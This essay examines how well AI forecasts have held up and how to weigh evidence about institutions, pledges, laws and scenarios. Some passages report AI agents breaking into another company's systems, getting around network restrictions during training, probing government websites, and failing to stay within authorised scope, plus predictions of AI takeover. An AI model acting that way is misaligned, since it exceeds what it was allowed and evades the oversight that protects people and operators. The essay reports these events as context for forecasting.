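In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The most common prediction was that it was 15 to 25 years away. They could not distinguish the experts' dates from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. They had expected this, because people learn to predict well from quick feedback, and nobody gets any on when human-level AI will arrive.

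It can be rational to always predict that AI is 20 years away. Someone who believes AI has a steady 3.4% chance of arriving each year will give a median about 20 years away until it arrives. But if that belief were right, the chance of going 60 years without success would be only one in eight, so the long wait is still evidence against the belief.

More recently, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams and then revised them. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. When FRI checked the questions that had resolved by 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated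 AI progress. For example, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%.

Forecasts made since then have also been too low, as Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He joined FRI's panel in August 2025, and his forecasts for the first two benchmarks below were higher than most panellists'.

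| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
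| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None so far |

The largest forecasting error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems in September 2026, though mathematicians may take years to validate it.

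Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and that experts did better. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months generally took six to 18. Todd has argued that AGI may come by 2030, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he also reports his own errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

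If, as he suggests, capabilities followed a faster trend than people assumed, nearly every benchmark forecast from that period would be too low. The misses should therefore count as something closer to one large mistake about the trend than to half a dozen independent ones.

### From benchmarks to structural change

The last row of the table is a reason not to respond to this record by moving every AI forecast earlier. The same people who underestimated progress on benchmarks correctly predicted that the wider economy would change little, and moving all their forecasts earlier would have made that prediction less accurate.

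Adopting the long-range views of the people with the best recent scores doesn't help much either. FRI compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions of its 2022 tournament with their estimates of existential risk and found no clear relation.

Superforecasters' tendency to predict no change serves them well on geopolitics but probably hurt them on AI benchmarks, where rapid change was the usual outcome. Forecasting structural change also requires predicting when a trend will break, and neither type of question gives forecasters much practice at that.

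AI forecasting systems offer a more direct test of whether skill carries over. According to Astral Codex Ten, specialised systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Such systems did significantly worse when FRI tried them on conditional questions about a year earlier. The experts consulted for the article expected this ability to improve gradually, and thought the systems still fell short of top superforecasters. Most forecasts about AI research are conditional, since they assume that nobody deliberately slows the work. A human or AI forecaster's excellent score on ordinary questions is therefore weak support for them.

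### One group's dates from 2018 to 2026

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has published its forecasts often enough for readers to follow how they changed. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates for AGI given by two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
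| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early entries are rough because Kokotajlo's definition varied and some medians were reconstructed from other statements. When the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the story stayed in 2027 because he still thought that was the single most likely year. The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a new median and so overstated how far the forecast had shifted.

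In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, partly because the group now expected a smaller research speedup before that point. But the group reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as only slightly earlier but better supported.

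The largest revision followed on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focus on when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo had put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%. In November all the forecasters in the group thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

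They reached these dates by several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
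| Use a simple model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several of the methods start from Anthropic's own figures or METR's analysis of them. The model behind the last method may also be wrong. The group inferred from METR's report that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. The few model runs that match this speedup come from a part of the model's range that nobody has been able to test. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their model went wrong somewhere and that they have not firmly established where. Adding a second condition, a speedup of 1.2 in May, moved its predictions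 later.

### Patel and Christiano in November

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He expects systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

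Patel cites METR's finding and Anthropic's 26% automation figure. He adds that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. This increase in usage doesn't show how much research output grew.

Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI systems have solved hundreds of open problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. Ord objects that there is little evidence that they can ask powerful new questions. Patel replies that AI research depends less on such questions than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand, whereas AI companies mainly want a training method that works, whether or not anyone can explain it. He gives the example of the transformer. A researcher friend of his argues that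 people could have invented it two years earlier using ideas that were already known.

The analogy fits the experiments described earlier, in which AI agents did well when they had a score to raise and poorly when they had to judge their own results. It is weaker when it comes to computing power, because checking a proof takes far less than the training runs that AI research depends on. Progress could therefore be slower in AI research, even if both kinds of problem require the same abilities.

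Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a world in which, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. Mowshowitz, who presents Christiano's new predictions as one of the prominent reactions to METR's report, summarises them as very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to 12 months, and a call to pause. "A reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%, so nobody will be able to score the statement if neither event happens within six months. Mother Jones describes the six-month worry as an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom think such risks are more likely a few years away.

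### Responsive or unstable

A large revision can be reasonable. Suppose a forecaster put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2028 at 25% in August and 60% in November. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 would justify the change, and METR's report could plausibly be that strong for a reader who largely trusts it.

Predictable revisions to a forecast are more suspicious than large ones. A forecaster who expects next month's news to raise a probability, on average, should raise it now. Kokotajlo moved his dates later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, then earlier three times. Seven coin tosses would switch between heads and tails at most once about 11% of the time, so this pattern is slight evidence that he reacts too slowly. Even that may be unfair, because the milestones differ and a consistent forecaster's median date should move later while nothing surprising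 happens. His revisions in both directions count in his favour, since someone defending a fixed conclusion would be unlikely to make them.

Mowshowitz thinks the November wave of updates as a whole came late. In his view, the companies had already revealed enough about their internal pace, and many people were only then correcting an earlier failure to update. He agrees with the direction of the updates but worries that some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

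The next test of these forecasters is how they respond to contrary evidence. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data than METR could, and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. If the acceleration at Anthropic is unique to Anthropic, forecasters who chose earlier dates because of it should make them later again. Naam had already argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that workplace data from OpenAI and Google contradict the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

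### Counting the witnesses

By mid-November a reader could have listed half a dozen well-informed people who had shortened their timelines, and taken the list as strong confirmation. Its value depends on how far their errors are likely to coincide. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. At ρ = 0.8, ten forecasters are worth 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 1.25.

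No one has measured ρ for this group, but there are good reasons to think it is high. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest influence on their revision. If METR overestimated the acceleration, everyone who relied on the report made the same mistake. The forecasters also influence one another. Lifland recalls moving his median to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved his to 2028 in 2025 mainly because of an argument that Lifland was helping to develop. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of his essay. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and has issued a similar warning.

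People with these ties can still be right, and each adds a separate judgement about what METR's evidence means. Patel had argued for longer timelines for months before finding it persuasive, so that judgement carries some weight. But the list should change a reader's view only slightly more than the report does on its own.

### Why experts disagree

People who disagree about the future of AI have had less productive discussions with each other than with those who share their views. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected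 slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some key areas.

The participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. Toner and colleagues distinguish four pictures:

- AI does a growing share of research and makes it 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive, overcoming each bottleneck as it appears.
- AI does a growing share of research, but the extra effort yields too little to keep the acceleration going.
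- AI automates some activities, and those it cannot do hold back the rest, as in Amdahl's law.
- AI automates existing work, but progress keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that only people can make.

A single observation can fit several of these views. In 2025, AI models were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software around the model and predict a quick catch-up. Likewise, automating more tasks might speed up the automation of the rest, or the tasks automated so far might be unusually easy to specify and check. Because each side can explain why events will return to its expectations, Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the dispute in advance.

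Experts also disagree about whether AI that excels at AI research would excel in other fields, and better data on research speed could not settle the question. The answer depends largely on how many examples a system needs to learn a new task and how often other fields require slow trial and error in the physical world. If systems need many examples and other fields often require such trial and error, AI companies could automate their own research well before the rest of the economy felt much effect.

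Their doubt about new data seems right for the people at either end, but too pessimistic for those in between. Patel's forecast moved by years within three months. The four pictures also imply different things about the work left to people. If progress keeps requiring new human contributions, researchers' jobs should keep gaining new tasks. If AI overcomes every bottleneck, it should climb a ladder that Toner and colleagues describe, from engineering to running experiments, generating ideas, and finally setting the direction of research. The time it takes to climb each rung would give some warning of when it might reach the top.

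The most informative rungs are the hardest to observe. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for generating ideas or setting direction, and they warn that evidence of progress in these areas may appear only shortly before full automation. Even so, the two camps could each record now how likely they think AI is to reach the third rung by a given date, which would make it hard for either to explain the result away.

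## Evidence about money, organisations and law

Expert forecasts are mostly about what AI systems will be able to do. The institutional claim is about how companies, legislatures and courts will respond, which even a perfect forecast of capability would leave open. Companies choose what to train and when. In autumn 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, and nobody could have predicted that delay from benchmark scores. Companies also negotiate with each other and respond to governments. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been setting up a joint standards body, but in October Inc. Russia, citing The Information, reported that they had not agreed on key issues. When the US government imposed export restrictions on Anthropic in June over possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model,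 the company temporarily closed access to the model.

### From universities to companies

Leading AI research has already moved from universities to companies, a structural change that has been measured well. The figures below come from Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, which draws on earlier work by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson.

| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
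|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs, by first job | 21% (2004) | Nearly 70% (2020) |
| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading results on 20 benchmarks, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences, counting any with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |

The same gap exists in computing power. In 2021, companies' models for recognising images were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. In Canada, academic demand for AI chips on the national research platform has risen 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only a fifth of that demand.

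Companies have kept their lead in building AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models for 2025, of which companies produced 87 on their own and universities produced one. Epoch AI picks these models by hand, using criteria such as record results and citations, so the list is not a census. The size of the shift also depends on whether one counts models or papers. In 2020, companies produced most of the largest models, but 62% of the conference papers still had no industry co-author.

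The rise in the share of new AI PhDs who join companies has since partly reversed. A forecaster who extended the earlier rise from 21% to 70% would have predicted about 82% for 2024, but Stanford HAI reports 65%, down from a peak of 77% in 2022. Over those two years, the number hired by companies in the United States and Canada rose slightly, from 280 to 288, while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Companies still kept their lead in models, so the share of graduates they hire is a poor guide to who builds the leading systems.

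Hiring was an early hint that leading AI research would move to industry. About half of new AI PhDs already went to industry in 2010, when companies built only 11% of the largest models. But companies would have hired these graduates to work on products whether or not leading research was about to move. To justify predicting the move, a forecaster needed to explain why it would happen, with evidence for each part of the explanation.

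*Who is leading in AI?* (2023) links the private sector's rise to a surge in computing power that academic laboratories could not afford alone. As a hypothetical example, if the leading experiment costs $100,000 and that cost triples every year, it will reach about $73 million after six years. A department whose budget grows by 5% a year can't keep up.

The cost of research did not by itself determine whether governments or companies would take over from universities. Particle physicists also came to need machines that no university could afford, and governments built shared laboratories such as CERN. The forecaster therefore had to compare government and company budgets. US federal agencies spent or planned to spend $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, and the European Union $1.2 billion, whereas Google spent roughly $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone in 2019. It also mattered whether companies had a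 reason to do basic research themselves. In AI they did, because basic and applied work overlap. For example, Google's researchers developed the transformer in 2017, and companies built it into their models almost immediately.

By 2019 a forecaster could have checked the costs, the budgets and the motive, and reasonably been confident. But the forecast would have come late, because about 72% of new AI PhDs were already going to industry.

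### Ranking the evidence by how hard it is to reverse

Forecasters of institutional change can usefully rank buildings, laws, plans and promises as evidence by who could reverse or abandon each one and what they would lose by doing so.

| Evidence | Example | Who can reverse it, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|
| Built data centres | 29.6 GW of power capacity for AI | The owners, who would lose much of what they spent |
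| Signed contracts | Anthropic's $900.9 billion of purchases and leases | The parties, by renegotiating or paying to leave |
| Laws with start dates | New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' audit duty | Legislatures and courts, usually through a slow public process |
| Spending and hiring plans | Organisations that expect AI to shrink their workforce | Managers, at the next budget |
| Voluntary pledges | The White House accord of September 2026 | The company, at some cost to its reputation |
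| Statements of intent | Speeches at AI summits | The speaker or a successor, at once |

The cost of reversing a commitment matters because it discourages those who don't intend to keep it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a company will still use outside evaluators in five years. If 90% of companies that will still use them sign a pledge with no penalty for breaking it, and so do 75% of those that won't, signing has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and raises the chance to 34%. A five-year contract with heavy penalties might attract 60% of the first group and 5% of the second. Signing it would then have a likelihood ratio of 12 and raise the chance from 30% to 84%.

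A commitment that is hard to reverse may still be weak evidence for a forecast. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That is strong evidence that companies will have a great deal of computing power, but little evidence of how they will use it, because the same chips can run automated researchers or answer customers' questions. Contracts for future capacity also depend on supply, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

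The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The date is good evidence that developers will face legal duties in New York, but weaker evidence that they will change their behaviour, because that depends on how strictly officials enforce the law.

Organisations often expect more change than they have made so far. In surveys reported by Stanford HAI, a third of organisations expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, and in nearly all functions the expected cuts were larger than those already observed. Either the larger cuts are still to come or managers overestimate them. Comparing each year's plans with the next year's cuts would show which.

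Statements of intent can change with the government. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) compares AI summit speeches by two American vice presidents. In 2023 Kamala Harris said the priority was to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". In 2025 J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A forecast of American policy based on Harris's speech would have been wrong within two years.

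### Two pledges from 2026

Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company has the most to lose from pausing when the race is close, so Anthropic withdrew the pledge in the situation where outsiders would have needed it most.

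The removal of the pledge was no better a guide to Anthropic's behaviour than the pledge had been, because Anthropic still delayed training its next model within the same year. A forecaster who took either the pledge or its removal as proof of whether Anthropic would stop gave the document too much weight.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models and keep them from hacking, have an internal team check these controls, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and put a board committee in charge of the results.

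Nobody can enforce the accord in court, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the document names no common auditor and no single method of testing. A company that wanted a rigorous audit and one that wanted a lenient one could both sign without giving anything up, so a signature is little evidence of which kind a company wants.

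In the accord's favour, its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and outsiders can now check whether each company has appointed an auditor. But American policy has been unsteady. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine leading models before release, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as an apparent move towards companies policing themselves instead.

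### Will outside evaluators become routine?

This claim could mean that every leading company hires an auditor of its choice, or that independent researchers examine each new model and publish what they find. The evidence for the first, weaker version is good. Six companies have committed to external assessment, Illinois' audit duty gives the practice some legal force, and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that a company will sometimes give outsiders access to sensitive work.

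For the stronger version, staffing is a serious obstacle. Business Standard reports that METR had around 35 employees and was struggling to hire researchers at salaries of up to $503,000. It was short of people rather than money, and has since secured about $71 million in commitments. The investigation at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Keeping a team of that size at each of the six companies would take 15 people, or 43% of METR's staff. Embedding evaluators permanently in several research groups at each company would take far more people.

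The companies also disagree about common rules. Inc. Russia reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia oppose the kind of regulation that the planned standards body would bring, because they say it would mainly protect today's market leaders from competition. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes a similar objection to the mandatory audits proposed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits, but firms that build many small custom models cannot. Rules that favour incumbents give the largest companies a reason to support them and other firms a reason to resist, so support from Anthropic or OpenAI is weaker evidence that a law will pass than it seems.

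Public funding would be better evidence than another pledge. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that Congress give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. If Congress did so for several years, the centre could train evaluators who are not paid by any company. For now, some outside review at the leading companies seems likely, but independent review of every leading model is only a possibility.

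### Will companies need far fewer human researchers?

Automation does not directly determine how many researchers a company employs. In the notation of the opening section, a company that wants *y* results a year, and gets *b* results from each researcher, needs

*x* = *y* / *b*

researchers. If AI raises *b* from two to six, a company that still wants 400 results needs 67 researchers instead of 200. If cheaper research leads it to want 1,200 results, it still needs 200, and if it wants 2,000, it needs 333. A forecast of falling headcount therefore requires evidence that *b* will grow faster than the company's appetite for research, and most studies of AI and productivity measure only *b*.

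The best evidence for a fall in demand for junior AI researchers comes from related jobs. Stanford HAI finds that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has dropped nearly 20% from its 2024 level, and surveyed organisations expect some of their largest cuts in software engineering. If companies need fewer juniors to write code, they may soon need fewer to run experiments. But the trend among young developers may not apply to AI researchers, and AI may not be the only cause of the drop. Almost half of the surveyed organisations expected little or no change in their workforce, and large job losses have not appeared in overall employment data.

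Direct evidence about researchers points the other way, though it is old. Companies hired slightly more new AI PhDs in 2024 than in 2022. METR's difficulty hiring suggests that people who can evaluate leading models are still scarce, even at half a million dollars a year. Neither fact rules out a later fall in hiring, since the hiring figures end before most of the automation that Anthropic reports.

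Outsiders could test the claim by comparing annual counts of research staff at each leading company, split by seniority, with the company's research output. The counts could overstate how many researchers a company needs, because it may keep some only so that rivals can't hire them. Until such figures exist, a forecaster has grounds to expect fewer junior coding jobs, but not to be confident that research staffs will shrink.

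### Will governments take direct control?

"Direct control" covers arrangements that differ greatly in strength. A government might own non-voting shares in a laboratory, hold a "golden share" that lets it veto dangerous decisions, have legal authority to block a training run, or own the laboratory outright. A prediction of "government control by 2028" can be scored only if the forecaster specifies which of these arrangements count.

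There is some evidence for each. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). On 30 November Amodei suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for public ownership because he considers AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

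All of these are statements, and the calls for control are especially weak evidence. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer observes that major technological revolutions eventually bring calls for far-reaching political control. If he is right, people would be calling for control now whether or not governments were about to take it, so the calls have a likelihood ratio close to 1. His observation does not show that governments will reject the calls.

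The June export restrictions are better evidence, because the government acted. They show that officials can use existing powers to interrupt access to a leading model. Such restrictions may also reduce the need for government ownership, since the government can stop a product without buying the company and paying to run it.

Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, draws a precedent from 1921, when Henry Ford bid to buy the government's factories at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River and lease the dam there. Congress rejected the bid, and the later Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) expanded public control of electric power. The case shows that Congress has sometimes chosen public control even when a private bidder was popular. But the government had already started building the dam and owned the factories when Ford made his offer. Declining to sell a public asset is much easier than taking over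 a private company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the case offers little support for a forecast of nationalisation.

Control might also be international. According to Inc. Russia, Sam Altman described three possibilities in a talk to OpenAI's staff: an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, and one developer becoming powerful enough to deny computing power to the rest. He reportedly included the last only for completeness. In the United States, a new interagency Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027. If it proposed a statutory power to block training, and Congress voted on it, that would be much firmer evidence than speeches. For now, further restrictions on particular models look far more probable than public ownership.

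### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast about institutions, unlike a forecast of an eclipse, can change what it predicts, because the people it concerns may read it. Investors who expect rapid automation may buy more chips and bring it forward, while legislators who expect it may pass laws that delay it.

Suppose research automation by 2028 has a 60% chance if nobody pays attention to forecasts, and each ten points of published probability provoke enough caution to lower the real chance by three. If *f* is the published forecast, then

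real chance = 60% − 0.3 × *f*.

Publishing a forecast of 60% lowers the event's probability to 42%, which makes the forecast wrong. Only a forecast of 46% stays correct after people react to it.

Sometimes no single forecast can still be accurate once it is published. For example, Congress might act only if the published forecast exceeds 50%, and automation might have a 30% chance if Congress acts and a 70% chance if it doesn't. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the actual chance is 70%, and if it is higher, the actual chance is 30%. The forecaster can avoid this problem only by publishing both conditional figures.

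Events in 2026 partly test how strongly people react to forecasts. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By IFP's account, the letter rested in part on a forecast that companies were close to fully automating AI research. IFP judges that claim uncertain but supported by data, and finds the dangers harder to measure.

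Soon afterwards, in August, OpenAI stopped one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

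Most of these pauses had a more immediate cause than forecasts. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the September pause to an agent that got around network restrictions during training, whereas the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to something that had already happened. Warnings may have made managers more willing to pause, but nobody has shown that a forecast alone caused a pause.

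Forecasts probably influenced the public calls for a slowdown more. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and Altman agreed within hours. On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation, while Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Yet Ya Libnan notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were "no new laws, no real enforcement". Competition helps explain this, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. Inc. Russia reports that Altman complained to staff that there were hardly any workable proposals for limiting the speed of development, and said that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind its rivals.

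### Why a date needs a policy condition

Amodei's November proposal shows how much a rule could change a forecast. He suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The pause would lengthen Ord's generation time, the time each round of improvement takes.

Suppose each round doubles the efficiency of AI software. If a round takes a month, efficiency grows 4,096-fold in a year. If the rule adds two or three months to every round, companies complete only four or three rounds a year, and efficiency grows 16-fold or eightfold. If a round originally takes six months, the rule reduces yearly growth only from fourfold to between 2.5-fold and 2.8-fold. The rule would therefore have its largest effect when rounds are short, which is the case that forecasters of an intelligence explosion describe. The calculation assumes that every company complies and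 makes no other progress while it waits, so the real effect would be smaller.

A forecaster who predicts "an intelligence explosion by 2029" must therefore say whether such a rule will exist by then. IFP cites a simple METR model that projects AI systems will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. That date comes from extending trends in capability, so it holds only if companies keep training new models at roughly their present pace.

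"Unless there is a slowdown" is too vague a condition for a forecast. Under IFP's definition of pacing, officials would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, they would encourage it to move staff and computing power towards safety research or towards spreading existing AI more widely. IFP points out that progress under this policy could still be much faster than it is today. Two forecasters who agree about everything else may therefore give different dates if one treats all pacing as a halt and the other has IFP's version in mind.

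Even a precise condition can have two meanings, because governments are more likely to intervene when progress is fast. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. Without a pause, research is automated by 2028 with 90% probability if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. Governments impose a pause in 60% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones.

If the question is what would happen if governments never intervened, the answer is the average of 90% and 20%, or 55%. If the question is how often automation arrives in the cases where no pause happens, the answer is lower, because most of the fast cases have dropped out. Fast cases without a pause have a probability of 20% and slow ones 45%, so the chance is

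(0.20 × 90% + 0.45 × 20%) / 0.65, or about 42%.

Both forecasters could truthfully write "if there is no pause" beside their figures. If a year passes without a pause, only the 42% should be scored against what happened. A legislator deciding whether to impose a pause needs the 55%.

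## Scenarios, and how to tell them from forecasts

A government that must decide what to do without a trustworthy probability can use scenario planning. Planners describe several futures, work out how each policy would fare in each, and look for a policy that does tolerably well in all of them.

### Testing plans against several futures

The oil company Shell made the method famous. In the early 1970s its planners, led by Pierre Wack, gave managers contrasting accounts of how the oil market might develop. In one, the producing countries restricted supply and the price rose sharply, which is roughly what happened in late 1973. The planners wanted managers to think about what they would do if cheap oil ended, which didn't require estimating how likely that was. The resemblance is weak evidence of foresight, because when a company writes several contrasting scenarios, one of them will often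 resemble what happens.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a computational version of scenario planning called robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). An analyst simulates a plan in a large number of futures, looks for the conditions in which it fails badly, and revises it. The analyst considers probabilities last, asking how likely those conditions would have to be for a different plan to be better.

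Suppose a government is deciding how to prepare for automated AI research. The table gives invented total costs in billions of dollars, including any damage the government fails to prevent.

| Plan | AI progress slows | It continues as now | It accelerates sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Set up a small team that can expand | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Start a crash programme | 6 | 5 | 6 |

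Compared with the best plan for each future, waiting can cost up to 14 billion more, the crash programme up to 6 billion more, and the small team up to 2 billion more. If the first two futures are equally likely, the small team has the lowest expected cost whenever the probability of acceleration is between 4% and 69%. Two officials who put that probability at 10% and 60% can therefore agree to choose the small team, provided they also agree on the costs and on which futures to include.

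### Five steps at 80%

A scenario can be useful for planning even if it is very unlikely. A reader who treats it as a forecast needs the probability of the whole story, and that falls with every step. If a story has five steps, each 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, its probability is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 33%.

The story will probably not come true, even though each step is likely. Adding a sixth step at 80% lowers its probability to 26%. Extra detail makes a story easier to picture but cannot make it more probable.

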